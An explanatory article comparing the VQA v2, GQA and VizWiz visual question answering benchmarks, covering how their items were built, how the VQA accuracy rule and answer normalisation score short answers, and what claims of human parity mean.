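# VQA v2, GQA and VizWiz: what short-answer visual question answering measures and how answers are scored

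## What visual question answering is and how the three benchmarks differ

Visual question answering is a task in which an AI system answers a question about an image, with both question and answer in ordinary language. VQA v2, GQA and VizWiz are benchmarks for this task. Each is a fixed collection of test items with a fixed scoring rule. In all three, the expected answer is one word or a short phrase. A program compares the system's answers with stored answers and gives a percentage score for the whole collection.

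### One item from each benchmark

One photograph in VQA v2 shows someone on top of a picnic table at a busy skatepark, with people watching in the background. This description comes from *captioned vqav2*, a copy of the dataset with image descriptions added, on the dataset-hosting platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face also lists the answers ten people gave to the question "What is he on top of?" Six wrote "picnic table", three wrote "table" and one wrote "skateboard". All ten answers are correct if he is standing on a skateboard on the table.

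The item from GQA has a single stored answer. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) shows a photograph of a brown bear sitting in a large cardboard box, with the question "What animal is in the box?" and the answer "bear". Many GQA questions take more steps to answer. One asks whether there is fruit to the left of the tray that holds the cup, so a system has to find the cup, then the tray under it, then look to the left of the tray.

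In VizWiz, the person who asks the question also took the picture and could not see it. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, give the example of a blind person who photographed some money and asked aloud, "What is this?" The stored answer is "10 euros". Someone else asked, "When is the expiration date?" The stored answer is "unanswerable" because the date is illegible or missing from the photograph.

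### What each dataset was meant to add

Small datasets of questions about images existed before 2015. One had 1,449 images and limited answers to 16 basic colours and 894 kinds of object. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set out to remove such restrictions in *VQA*. They took 204,721 photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of scenes with several objects, and had online workers write three questions about each. They added 50,000 clip-art scenes for researchers who wanted to study reasoning without the difficulties of real photographs.

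Agrawal and colleagues proposed visual question answering because they were dissatisfied with image captioning, the task of describing a picture in a sentence. A system could write a passable caption with only a coarse idea of the scene, and nobody had a reliable way to grade captions automatically. A question can be about any detail, such as the kind of cheese on a pizza, and the answer is usually short enough for a program to check.

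The answers to the 2015 questions turned out to be too easy to guess. A system could get 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is" right by answering "tennis" without using the picture. Such a regularity is called a language prior. To weaken these priors, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, looked for a second, similar photograph for each question that would give a different answer. For example, "Where is the child sitting?" now comes with two pictures, and the answers are "fridge" and "arms". A system that ignores the image has to answer both the same way, so it gets at least one wrong. The VQA project released the full resulting dataset, VQA v2, in April 2017. It has 1,105,904 questions and is roughly twice the size of the photographic part of the original.

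Gurari and colleagues objected that the questions in every earlier dataset they surveyed were contrived, because a program generated them or people wrote them for the dataset without needing the answers. VizWiz instead draws on a phone application of the same name, released in May 2011, that let blind people send a photograph and a spoken question to human helpers. They asked about things they wanted to know, such as what an oven is set to or who a letter is for. The data also contain a good deal of blur, bad framing and clipped speech, which a test of practical usefulness should include.

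GQA followed in 2019. Hudson and Manning argued that existing questions rarely required much beyond recognising an object, that systems could still score too well by guessing, and that nobody could tell why a system failed because the datasets didn't record what each question required. So they had a program write the questions from scene graphs, which are structured lists of the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. Each question comes with the steps that lead to its answer. Hudson and Manning concede that the questions are less natural than those people write, but accept this in exchange for control over the content of the test.

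These datasets led to public competitions. The VQA Challenge ran every year from 2016 to 2021, with results announced at a workshop of CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. In 2025 the series won the Mark Everingham Prize, which a technical committee of the engineering association IEEE gives for selfless contributions that benefit other computer vision researchers. Mila's *Aishwarya Agrawal awarded Everingham Prize 2025* (2025) reports that the prize went to Aishwarya Agrawal, Yash Goyal, Ayush Shrivastava, Dhruv Batra, Devi Parikh and their collaborators, and that the committee announced it at the International Conference on Computer Vision in Hawaii. The citation credits the challenges with "stimulating a new strand of vision and language research". The VizWiz series is still running. Its workshop on 4 June, Gurari and Prasad's *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2026), covered videos as well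 as images by blind people.

### The benchmarks side by side

| | VQA v2 | GQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of images | COCO photographs | COCO and Flickr photographs with scene graphs | Blind people's own phone photographs |
| Who or what wrote the questions | Online workers, typing | A program, working from scene graphs | Blind people, speaking |
| Number of items | 1,105,904 | About 22.7 million generated; 1.7 million in the balanced version | 31,173 at first release |
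| Reference answers per item | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Scoring rule | VQA accuracy | Exact match | VQA accuracy |
| Main paper | Goyal and colleagues | Hudson and Manning | Gurari and colleagues |

An item in the table is one image paired with one question. The same image can occur in several items, and in VQA v2 the same question occurs with different images. A reference answer is an answer stored with the item. For VQA v2 and VizWiz, ten online workers each supplied one per item. For GQA, the program that generated the question also derived the answer from the scene graph.

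Under exact match, an answer counts only if it is the same string of characters as a reference answer. According to GQA's evaluation page, each answer gets one point for a match and zero otherwise, and the score is the average over all questions. In the example above, "bear" earns the point and "brown bear" earns nothing. VQA accuracy also compares strings, but an answer gets more credit if more of the ten people wrote it. In the skatepark example, "picnic table" earns full credit and "skateboard" earns a fraction.

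The benchmarks are not interchangeable. Gurari and colleagues tested three systems trained on VQA v2 on VizWiz, where they scored between 13% and 15%. Versions of the same systems reached about 47% after further training on VizWiz. Much of the gap came from the systems' answer vocabulary rather than their ability to interpret images. These older systems chose from a fixed list of the 3,000 most frequent answers in their training data, and only 824 of the 3,000 most frequent VizWiz answers were also among the top 3,000 in VQA v2.

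Hudson and Manning ran a similar cross-benchmark test with the MAC system. It scored 39.8% on GQA when trained on VQA, against 54.1% when trained on GQA. On VQA, it scored 52.1% when trained on GQA and 68.3% when trained on VQA. Both sets of results come from an earlier generation of systems, but they show that part of a system's skill at one benchmark was specific to that benchmark's questions and answers.

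The three benchmarks also have different practical ceilings. People scored 83.3% on the photographs of the 2015 VQA dataset, 75% on VizWiz and 89.3% on GQA, though these figures come from different methods. For VizWiz, Gurari and colleagues compared one person's answer with the other nine people's, so every disagreement over wording lowered the score. For GQA, Hudson and Manning collected five people's answers to each of 4,000 random questions and scored the majority answer, which removes occasional individual mistakes. A system scoring 75% would match the human figure on VizWiz but fall 14 points short of it on GQA.

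### Splits and test servers

Benchmark makers divide their items into splits. Developers train a system on the training split, use the validation split to compare versions and choose settings, and report the score from the test split. VQA's download page lists 443,757 training, 214,354 validation and 447,793 test questions for VQA v2. VizWiz started with 20,000 training, 3,173 validation and 8,000 test items. These sizes can change between releases. Hugging Face's dataset card for VizWiz-VQA, which describes the copy used by the evaluation program lmms-eval, lists 4,319 validation items and the same 8,000 test items.

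GQA has four parts, with 70% of the data for training and 10% each for validation, testing and a competition. Hudson and Manning kept all questions about one image in the same part, so that systems wouldn't be tested on images they had seen in training.

The public can download the images and questions in the VQA v2 test split, but not the reference answers, which are kept on a server. A developer runs the system locally and uploads the system's answers, and the server returns the overall accuracy. This stops anyone from training on the test answers, on purpose or by accident.

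There is a slower way to spoil a test, which hidden answers alone do not prevent. A team that may submit as often as it likes can try many small changes and keep whichever ones happen to raise the score. Some of them will have helped by luck, on these particular items, and will do nothing for new images. This is overfitting to the test. The rules that VQA (2021) published for its sixth challenge guard against it by dividing the test split again:

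- Test-dev is for debugging and trial runs, with up to ten submissions a day.
- Test-standard is the default for published results and feeds the public leaderboard. Users may submit once a day and five times in all.
- Test-challenge decides the winners of the competition.
- Test-reserve is a check on the rest. The organisers never publish its results, but a large gap between a system's scores on test-standard and test-reserve prompts an investigation.

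Agrawal and colleagues at first allowed unlimited submissions to test-dev, but the rules are now stricter. Developers may still submit to test-dev more often than to any other part of the test set, so a VQA v2 percentage needs the name of its split beside it. The organisers ask papers to report test-standard scores.

GQA (2020) used the same kind of server for its competition, with the same limits of one upload a day and five in total outside the trial phase. GQA also has a split called test-dev, but for a different reason. Its makers recommend using it instead of the validation split during development because some of the ready-made image data they distribute came from a program trained on the validation images, which can make validation scores misleading.

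### What a percentage is compared with

A score of 58% is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is a simple or deliberately handicapped system tested on the same questions. On the 2015 dataset, Agrawal and colleagues found that answering "yes" to every question scored 29.7% on test-dev. They also trained a question-only baseline, a network that never received the image, which scored 50.4%. The matching network with the image scored 57.8%.

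Adding the image raised that network's score by about seven points, but it helped people far more. In a separate measurement on test-standard, people scored 40.8% when they saw only the questions and 83.3% when they also saw the images. Without the images, the network scored higher than people, probably because it had learned from the training split which answers usually go with which questions, and the people had not.

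VQA v2 was a response to such results, and it reduced the problem without removing it. When Goyal and colleagues trained and tested on the new data, their question-only baseline still reached 43.0% on the validation split. The best system they tried, the 2016 challenge winner, reached 59.1%. A system with no access to the image could therefore reach well over half of the winner's score, although this does not show that the winner earned its points in the same way.

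Today's systems score much higher than these, and they write their answers freely instead of choosing from a list. Their scores still depend on the questions, the stored answers and the rule for matching strings, as well as on what the system can recognize in an image. What can we infer about image understanding from such a score?

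## Why answers are limited to one word or a short phrase

These benchmarks measure only what a system can express in a few words. Agrawal and colleagues chose short answers in 2015 because they wanted a task that required many skills and still had a clear measure of progress. They argued that questions about an image tend to ask for a specific fact, so one to three words are often enough.

Captions were much harder for a program to grade, because two people can describe a photograph well in different words. In spring 2015 the COCO project ran a captioning challenge in which a server compared each caption with reference captions written by people. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) reports that a set of captions by people ranked 13th out of 16 entries on BLEU-4, a common scoring formula. Human judges, however, rated 64% of the captions by people as at least equal to another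 person's caption, compared with 27% of the captions from one of the two winning systems.

The formula's scores also depended heavily on the number of references. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) found in *Microsoft COCO Captions* that captions written by people scored 0.217 on BLEU-4 with five references per image and 0.471 with forty. The score rose because there were more wordings to match, not because the captions were better.

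Full sentences and multiple choice were alternatives to short answers. FM-IQA, another 2015 dataset, allowed full-sentence answers, with a proposal that human judges grade them. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, object that human grading is too slow and expensive for a developer who wants to know whether a small change has helped. Multiple choice is cheap to grade, and Agrawal and colleagues offered a version with 18 options per question. Their best network scored 62.7% on it, compared with 57.8% without options. Kafle and Kanan think multiple choice reveals too much, since the correct answer is always among the options.

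### Answer lengths in the three datasets

Agrawal and colleagues asked online workers to answer with "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence", to be matter-of-fact, and to leave out opinions and conversational language. People who wrote captions for COCO photographs, by contrast, had to use at least eight words.

Gurari and colleagues gave the same "brief phrase" instruction to the workers who answered the VizWiz questions. The answers still came out longer:

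| Words in the answer | VQA, 2015 photographs | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| One | 89.32% | 67.32% |
| Two | 6.91% | 20.74% |
| Three | 2.74% | 8.24% |

By Gurari and colleagues' own count, about a third of VizWiz answers are longer than one word, although they also write that nearly half are. They attribute the longer answers partly to the many blind people who wanted text read to them, such as the words on a package. They give the mean length as 1.66 words, but the shares they list for each answer length imply a mean closer to 1.5.

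The 2015 answers are short but varied, with 23,234 different one-word answers for the photographs alone. However, "yes" makes up 23% of all answers and "no" another 15%.

GQA has only 1,878 possible answers, all based on a cleaned-up version of the vocabulary in its scene graphs. Hudson and Manning also generated a full-sentence answer for each question. For example, the full answer to "Is there a red apple in the picture?" might be "No, there is an apple, but it is green". The accuracy score uses only the short answer, "no", so a system earns the same point whether or not it detected the green apple.

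Short answers also reduce ambiguity, according to Wu and colleagues (2016) in another survey titled *Visual Question Answering*, because they push people towards more specific questions and answers. This works well for the colour of a bus but less well for "Where is the dog?", a question from the 2015 data to which ten people gave nine different answers, including "on floor", "inside" and "by his food".

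### Why the makers rejected similarity scores

Even with short answers, a program could give partial credit for a similar word. Agrawal and colleagues considered two kinds of similarity score and rejected both.

BLEU and ROUGE count shared sequences of words. BLEU comes from machine translation. For each length from one to four words, it finds the share of the sequences in the system's text that also occur in a reference. If these shares are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, the usual score is

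BLEU-4 = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where b is a penalty for text that is shorter than the references. The answer "bear" contains no sequence of two, three or four words. Only p₁ is left, and it is 1 if the reference is also "bear" and 0 if it is anything else. That is exact match with extra steps. ROUGE, which comes from text summarisation, looks at the share of the reference's sequences that the system reproduced, and for one-word answers it reduces to the same thing.

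Two-word answers do allow partial credit, but it would often go to wrong answers. If the reference is "brown bear", then "black bear" matches one of the two words and p₁ is 0.5. Synonyms also remain a problem, because "sofa" and "couch" don't match. Agrawal and colleagues added that BLEU and ROUGE agreed poorly with human judgement even on captions, where whole sentences can be compared.

Gurari and colleagues nevertheless reported BLEU for VizWiz alongside VQA accuracy, because they believed nearly half the answers were longer than one word. The three systems trained on VQA v2 scored 0.000 on BLEU on VizWiz, although some of their answers earned credit under VQA accuracy. BLEU multiplies the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match, so a test set with no matching four-word sequence scores zero however many one-word answers are right.

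Word embeddings have a different weakness. Word2Vec, the method Agrawal and colleagues discuss, represents each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that tend to surround it, so words from similar contexts get similar numbers. "Left" and "right" appear in much the same sentences, so their embeddings are close together even though they are opposite answers to a question about an image. A score based on closeness would give a system credit for answering "left" when the correct answer is "right".

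An older measure, Wu-Palmer similarity, had the same problem. It was used for DAQUAR, an early dataset with 1,449 images, and scores two words from 0 to 1 by how close they are in a hierarchy of word meanings. In Kafle and Kanan's examples, "eagle" scores 0.96 against "bald eagle" and "bird" scores 0.88 against it, which seems reasonable, but "black" scores 0.91 against "white". DAQUAR's scoring multiplied every score below 0.9 by 0.1, which was meant to remove undeserved credit. This lowers "bird" to 0.088 but leaves "black" for "white" at 0.91.

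Without the cut-off, Wu-Palmer similarity was too generous to be of much use in judging a system. In results that Wu and colleagues collected for the COCO-QA dataset, a guessing baseline scored 73.4% by this measure and 6.7% by exact match.

Exact match has the opposite problem, because it can mark correct answers wrong. Kafle and Kanan point out that it penalizes "dog" as much as "zebra" when the correct answer is "dogs". Agrawal and colleagues knew that people may write "happy" or "joyful" and mean much the same, so they collected ten answers to each question to give the common wordings a chance to appear. They accepted that the rule would still reject some correct answers, in return for never treating "left" as a near match for "right".

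Exact match works less well as answers get longer, because the number of valid wordings grows with each word. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024), the field still had no widely agreed metric, and exact match suited only datasets where most answers are single words.

### Choosing from a list

Short, repetitive answers also made systems easier to build, because developers could treat the task as classification. Each label was one answer from a fixed list, called a closed answer vocabulary.

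Agrawal and colleagues made their answer list by counting the answers in the training and validation data and keeping the 1,000 most frequent. Their network turned the image and the question into numbers, combined them, computed a probability for each answer on the list, and output the most probable one. It never composed a phrase, so "black and white" was a single item with no built-in connection to "black" or "white". "Banana" and "bananas" were also separate items.

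Those 1,000 answers covered 82.67% of the answers people had given. The network could not produce the remaining 17%, however well it interpreted the image. Kafle and Kanan found that coverage was lower in Visual Genome, a dataset with longer and more varied answers, where the 1,000 most frequent answers covered only 65%.

Later systems used lists of about 3,000 answers. *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes the winner of the 2017 VQA Challenge. The winning system's list contained the 3,129 correct answers that appeared more than eight times in the VQA v2 training data. About 7% of the training questions had no correct answer on this list. The network still trained on those questions and learned to give every listed answer a low score in such cases.

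One might expect a longer list to raise the score considerably, but it did not. Agrawal and colleagues got 56.9% with 500 answers, 57.8% with 1,000 and 58.2% with 2,000. Teney and colleagues tried a wider range on the VQA v2 validation split:

| Answers on the list | Overall score | Yes/no questions | Questions with other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 278 | 59.6% | 79.9% | 48.9% |
| 1,656 | 63.1% | 80.2% | 55.7% |
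| 3,129 | 63.2% | 80.1% | 55.8% |
| 3,793 | 63.3% | 80.2% | 55.9% |

The last column leaves out questions answered with a number. With only 278 possible answers, the system came within four points of its overall score with 3,129. It lost seven points on open questions, but the overall score fell less because it also includes yes/no questions. Systems of this generation therefore needed little more than a few hundred common answers to get a respectable VQA v2 score.

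An answer list made for one dataset could fail badly on another, as the small overlap between VizWiz and VQA v2 answers showed. Within GQA's own data, no answers are missing from the list, because all 1,878 are known in advance. When Hudson and Manning tested human performance on GQA, people could type any answer, but the interface suggested the most similar ones from the list. The people who scored 89.3% therefore had some help with the expected wording.

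Today's generative models write their answers as free-form text. Developers add an instruction to answer briefly to each question, because a correct full sentence would not match a one-word reference answer.

### What a short answer leaves out

Explanations fit the short-answer format worst. On "why" questions in the 2015 data, people who could see the image scored 21.5%, compared with 96.4% on questions beginning "is there". They presumably understood the pictures equally well, but there are many ways to word a reason. Kafle and Kanan found that for more than 59% of "why" questions, fewer than three of the ten people gave the same answer. When asked "Why would you say this woman is strong?", some people mentioned a headstand, another wrote that she was standing upside down on a stool, and five answered "yes".

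A simple question-only baseline scored 16.2% on "why" questions, on a different part of the test set. The scoring therefore barely distinguishes a person looking at the picture from a program answering without it. "Why" questions are only 1.2% of the data, so this has little effect on the overall score, and a high overall score is no evidence that a system can explain what it sees. GQA contains no "why" questions.

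The format also discourages hedging. "Maybe", "unknown", "don't know" and "not sure" together make up about 0.2% of the 2015 answers. People were not always certain, however. Agrawal and colleagues separately asked each worker whether the answer was correct, with "no", "maybe" and "yes" as the options, but the scoring rule ignores these ratings. The rule also penalizes a system for expressing doubt, because "probably a horse" does not match "horse". A system that is 60% sure therefore scores best by answering as if it were certain.

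A question can have more than one correct answer. If a table holds a cup and a book, "What is on the table?" has at least two good short answers, and the most complete answer, "a cup and a book", may match none of the references. Hudson and Manning avoided questions about relations that tend to hold for several objects at once. This makes GQA easier to score but removes a common kind of question from the test. VQA v2 includes such questions. In one training item, the question is what is on a coffee table, and the answer is "candles".

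A partly correct answer scores zero unless it is among the reference answers. If the references are all "bald eagle", a system that recognises a bird but not the species scores zero, just like one that answers "yes". In VizWiz, one person photographed some pills and asked what type they were, and the agreed answer is "unsuitable image". A system that could make out the pills' colour but not their name would get no credit for giving the colour, even though the person asking might find it useful.

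## How VQA accuracy turns ten human answers into a score

VQA v2 and VizWiz store ten people's answers for each item, so the scoring program has to decide what an answer is worth if only some of them gave it. Agrawal and colleagues introduced the rule in 2015 as a short formula:

accuracy = min(n / 3, 1)

Here n is the number of people who gave the same answer as the system, and min takes the smaller of the two values. An answer gets a third of the mark if one person gave it, two thirds if two did, and full marks if three or more did. The system's overall score is the average over all questions.

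Most accounts stop there, but a footnote in the 2015 paper adds a step. The program grades each answer ten times, leaving out a different person each time, and averages the ten results. *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017), which describes a simple system for the task, writes out the full rule:

accuracy = (1/10) × [min(n₁ / 3, 1) + min(n₂ / 3, 1) + … + min(n₁₀ / 3, 1)]

where n₁ is the number of matching people once the program has left out the first person, n₂ the number without the second, and so on.

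### The five possible scores

Suppose three of the ten people gave the system's answer. In seven of the ten rounds, the program leaves out someone who answered differently, so all three matches remain and the round scores 1. In the other three, it leaves out one of the matching people, so two matches remain and the round scores 2/3. The average is (7 × 1 + 3 × 2/3) / 10, or 90%.

The same calculation for other numbers of matches gives:

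| Matching people | Rounds without one of them | Rounds without someone else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10 × 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 × 0 | 9 × 1/3 | 30% |
| 2 | 2 × 1/3 | 8 × 2/3 | 60% |
| 3 | 3 × 2/3 | 7 × 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 4 × 1 | 6 × 1 | 100% |

Five or more matches also score 100%. Full marks therefore require at least four matching people, although the short formula gives them for three. *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2018) lists the same five values for the official program. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues, 2022) defines the score with a shortcut, min(0.3 × n, 1). The shortcut works because each matching person is present in nine of the ten rounds and adds a third of a mark in each, up to the cap.

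In the skatepark example, "picnic table" scores 100%, "table" 90% and "skateboard" 30%.

The threshold of three matches suits ten answers per question, but Jolly and colleagues point out that it might not be valid for a dataset with five or twenty. Three is a majority of five answers but a small minority of twenty.

### Normalisation

Before comparing two strings, the program removes differences that rarely affect the meaning, such as capital letters. This clean-up is called normalisation. VQA's *Results Format Overview* lists the steps in this order:

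1. Change capital letters to lowercase, so "Laptop" becomes "laptop".
2. Remove periods except in decimals, so "p.m." becomes "pm" but "2.5" stays as it is.
3. Change number words to digits, so "two" becomes "2".
4. Remove the articles "a", "an" and "the".
5. Add missing apostrophes to contractions, so "dont" becomes "don't".
6. Replace other punctuation with a space, except for apostrophes and colons. A comma between digits disappears without leaving a space, so "100,978" becomes "100978".

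VQA keeps apostrophes because removing them would turn "girl's" into "girls", and colons because they often belong to a time, such as 2:50.

The code differs from this list in some details. The copy of the script on Hugging Face, credited to aagrawal (2022), handles punctuation and periods first. The order matters for an answer like "two.", which wouldn't match the number word "two" and be converted to "2" if the period were still attached.

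There are other quirks:

- The number words stop at ten, so "eleven" does not match "11".
- "None" becomes "0". This is sensible for "How many dogs are there?", but the script does it whatever the question is.
- If a question asks which letter is on a sign and the answer is "A", the script removes it as an article and leaves an empty string.
- The script's list of punctuation marks doesn't include the percent or dollar sign, so "50%" does not match "50".

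The script doesn't correct spelling or convert plurals to singulars.

Normalisation can make a correct answer score zero if the script treats the system's answer and the reference answers differently. In aagrawal's copy, the system's answer goes through every step, but the references go through only the punctuation steps, and they skip even those if all ten are identical. So if ten people wrote "t-shirt" and the system also answers "t-shirt", the script changes the system's answer to "t shirt", finds no match and gives it zero. A stored reference of "none" would also fail to match, because the script changes the system's "none" to "0".

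By the 2021 challenge, the VQA organisers had fixed what they called a minor bug in the evaluation code, which caused "inconsistent processing of ground-truth and predicted answers for some cases". They report that the fix changed scores by about 0.1 percentage points, so it matters only when two systems are almost tied. The copy of the code on Hugging Face probably predates the fix.

### A worked example

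Here is an invented item. Ten people look at a photograph of a desk and answer the question "What is on the desk?" Five write "laptop", three write "computer", one writes "notebook" and one writes "macbook". Five systems then answer the same question:

| System's answer | After normalisation | Matching people | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| laptop | laptop | 5 | 100% |
| a laptop | laptop | 5 | 100% |
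| computer | computer | 3 | 90% |
| notebook | notebook | 1 | 30% |
| laptop computer | laptop computer | 0 | 0% |

For "laptop", at least four matching people remain no matter whom the program leaves out, so every round scores 1. For "notebook", only one person matches, so the round that leaves out that person scores 0 and each of the other nine scores 1/3.

"Laptop computer" scores zero, although eight of the ten people wrote one of its two words. "Computer" is vaguer than "notebook", yet it scores three times as much because more people wrote it. Partial credit under this rule therefore depends on how many people used a wording, which is only loosely related to how accurate the wording is.

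### When people disagree

If six people answer "yes" and four answer "no", both answers have at least four matches, so both score 100%. Kafle and Kanan, in *Visual Question Answering*, found that for more than 13% of the yes/no questions in the 2015 data, more than three people had given each answer. A system scores 100% on those questions whether it answers "yes" or "no".

A minority answer can also earn substantial credit when the split is less even. If eight people give one answer and two give the other, the minority answer still scores 60%. (Kafle and Kanan give 67%, which is what the formula yields without the averaging step.) "Yes" was the majority answer to 58% of the yes/no questions, but Kafle and Kanan report that a system answering "yes" every time would score 71% on them. The extra 13 points come from partial credit on questions where most people said "no", for which "yes" must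 have earned about 30% of the available credit on average.

Jolly and colleagues object that the rule doesn't depend on whether an answer is the most common one. As part of a longer metric, they propose dividing the number of people who gave the system's answer by the number who gave the most common answer. For the desk item, "laptop" would still score 100%, but "computer" would fall to 60% and "notebook" to 20%. In the six-to-four split, "no" would get 67%. The difference in overall score was smaller, with the predictions they tested on VQA v2 scoring 51.6% under the standard rule and 49.5% under this one.

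Their alternative also removes a second oddity of the standard rule. Under that rule, an item has no answer worth 100% unless at least four people agree. In "Where is the dog?", the question with nine different answers, "on floor" occurs twice and everything else once, so the best possible score is 60%, even for a system that locates the dog correctly. The same limit applies to most "why" questions, because fewer than three people gave the same answer.

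Disagreement among the human answers lowers the maximum score for a whole benchmark. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues calculated this maximum for systems that choose from a fixed list of answers. It was 92.9% on the VQA v2 validation questions with a list of 3,129 answers, and 86.2% on VizWiz with a list of 3,112. On GQA it was 99.9%, because each question has only one reference answer and so disagreement can't lower the score.

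The 92.9% maximum is below 100% because people disagree on some answers and because some correct answers are not on the system's list. How much each contributes is unclear. The 2022 paper counts 98% of the questions as answerable from the list, which would make disagreement the main cause. But Teney and colleagues found no correct answer on a list of the same length for about 7% of their training questions, which alone could account for the shortfall. A generative model has no such list, so its maximum on VQA v2 is at least 92.9% but still below 100%.

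The ten people often disagree because they word the same answer differently, the question is ambiguous or someone makes a mistake. Jolly and colleagues found that all ten gave the same answer for only 33% of validation items in VQA v2 and 3% in VizWiz.

### Why people score only 83.30%

Agrawal and colleagues report that people scored 83.30% overall on the 2015 photographs, with 95.77% on yes/no questions, 83.39% on questions answered with a number and 72.67% on the rest. These figures measure how well people agree with one another, because each person's answer is graded only against other people's answers.

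On the desk item, each of the five people who wrote "laptop" agrees with four others and scores 100%. Each of the three who wrote "computer" agrees with two others and scores 67%. The people who wrote "notebook" and "macbook" match nobody and score 0. The human average is (5 × 100 + 3 × 67 + 0 + 0) / 10, or about 70%, though none of the ten made a mistake. A system that answers "laptop" scores 100%.

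This comparison is also the reason for the averaging step. Each person has only nine others to match, while a system could match any of ten, which would give it a slight advantage. Grading the system against nine people at a time treats it like an eleventh person answering the same question. A system that can predict the most common answer still has an advantage.

That advantage is smaller when there are fewer ways to word an answer. People who agree that a dog is asleep all write "yes" and each score 100%, but people who agree about where it is sleeping may write "floor", "on floor" and "on the rug". People scored 95.59% on questions beginning "what sport" but 43.56% on those beginning "where". Agrawal and colleagues suggested that exact string matching might explain the lower agreement outside yes/no questions.

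### What "above human" means

The 83.30% belongs to the 2015 dataset. VQA v2 has its own human score, which is lower. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering*, compare it with the score of AliceMind-MMU, a system they built at the Chinese company Alibaba. The table adds the 2015 figures:

| | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
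| People, 2015 photographs | 83.30% | 95.77% | 83.39% | 72.67% |
| People, VQA v2 | 80.83% | 95.48% | 81.29% | 67.97% |
| AliceMind-MMU, VQA v2 | 81.26% | 93.55% | 72.01% | 72.67% |

(The two figures of 72.67% are a coincidence.)

AliceMind-MMU scored 0.43 points higher than people overall, a result Zhang covered in the South China Morning Post article *Alibaba’s algorithm-powered machine outperforms humans in understanding visuals for the first time*. But it was about two points behind people on yes/no questions and nine behind on numbers. It led overall only because of the "other" category, where the wording of answers varies most and lowers people's scores most.

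The system was well prepared to predict popular wordings. Yan and colleagues trained its main models on people's answers to the VQA v2 training questions, using targets that allowed for partial credit, and had 46 models vote on each answer. A person answering the desk question has no particular reason to prefer "laptop" to "notebook", but a system trained on hundreds of thousands of answered questions can learn which word people usually write.

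Some of the system's lead over people may still reflect real knowledge. Yan and colleagues sorted 1,000 validation questions by the ability they required. On those needing specialized recognition, such as identifying a breed of dog, the system scored 68% and people 60%. They suggest that the system had memorized more specialized knowledge than the people who answered, which is plausible. On questions about text in the image, however, people scored 77% and the system 52%.

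The claim that the system reads clocks better than people is weaker. The system scored 86% and people scored 61%, but on only seven questions. People can also read a clock correctly but write the time differently, and "2:50" and "2:50 pm" do not match after normalisation. On the 2015 photographs, people scored 59% on questions beginning "what time".

The human score also depends on which questions are in the sample. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) report that people scored 80.78% on test-dev and 84.73% on part of the validation data. On the validation questions that Yan and colleagues used, people scored 78.69%. The highest and lowest of these scores differ by six points, so a system's score should be compared with a human score on the same questions.

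Later systems have a clearer lead over people. Lan, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement*, cite a score of 84.03% on the VQA v2 test set for BEiT-3, a vision-language model that they call the strongest on this task. But a lead of several points over the human score doesn't by itself show better vision. A system that recognized what people recognize and always gave their most common answer would score at least 92.9% on the validation questions, compared with roughly 80% for people.

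Lan and colleagues also tested how BEiT-3's accuracy varied with people's confidence in their own answers. They divided 3,248 validation items into three equal groups by confidence. The model scored 92.1% on the most confident group, 84.5% on the middle group and 75.9% on the least confident. Lan and colleagues conclude that uncertain items make it harder for a model to predict the best answer. But part of the drop may come from the scoring rule. The average number of different answers per item rose from about 3.1 in the most confident group to 4.8 in the least confident, so fewer people gave each answer, which lowers the score a system can get.

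A more direct way to compare systems with people is to ask new questions. Sheng and colleagues had online workers look at photographs from the same COCO collection and try to find questions that the winner of the 2020 VQA Challenge would get wrong. Each success took about five attempts, or four minutes. Other workers checked that the questions were valid and that the system's answers were wrong, and ten people then answered each question. The resulting set has 28,522 questions and uses the same scoring rule as VQA v2.

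People scored 91.18% on the new test questions, ten points higher than on VQA v2. UNITER, a model that was not used to choose the questions, scored 73.57% on VQA v2, seven points behind people, and 26.94% on the new set, 64 points behind. The best model tested reached 33.52%, helped by its ability to read text in images. The models were at a disadvantage because the workers kept only questions that a similar system had answered wrongly, and all of the models date from 2021 or earlier.

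## VQA v2: paired images that give the same question different answers

In the 2015 data, the first few words of a question often predicted the answer. "Tennis" was right for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Zhang, Goyal and colleagues found in *Yin and Yang* (2015) that "white" was right for 23% of those beginning "What color are the".

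The most extreme case that Goyal and colleagues report is questions that begin "Do you see a". A system that answered "yes" to all of them, without reading the rest of the question, scored 87%. The question writers could see the photograph, so they rarely asked about a clock tower unless there was one in it.

Yes/no questions were generally easy to guess. Zhang and colleagues found that "yes" was the right answer to 68% of them and that a network given only the question answered more than 78% correctly. VQA v2 keeps the 2015 questions but pairs most of them with a second photograph to make guessing less effective.

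### Why each question needs its own balance

Goyal and colleagues explain why a simpler fix, evening out the answers over the whole dataset so that "no" is as common as "yes", would fail. In the 2015 data, questions beginning "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98% of the time, and those beginning "Is the man standing" had the answer "no" 69% of the time. Even if the totals were equal, a system could still answer "yes" about clocks and "no" about standing men.

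An answer's share of the whole dataset can also hide the problem. Agrawal and colleagues found that "tennis" makes up only 0.44% of all answers in the 2015 photographic data, but it is common among answers to the sport questions.

Goyal and colleagues put the point in terms of entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

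entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

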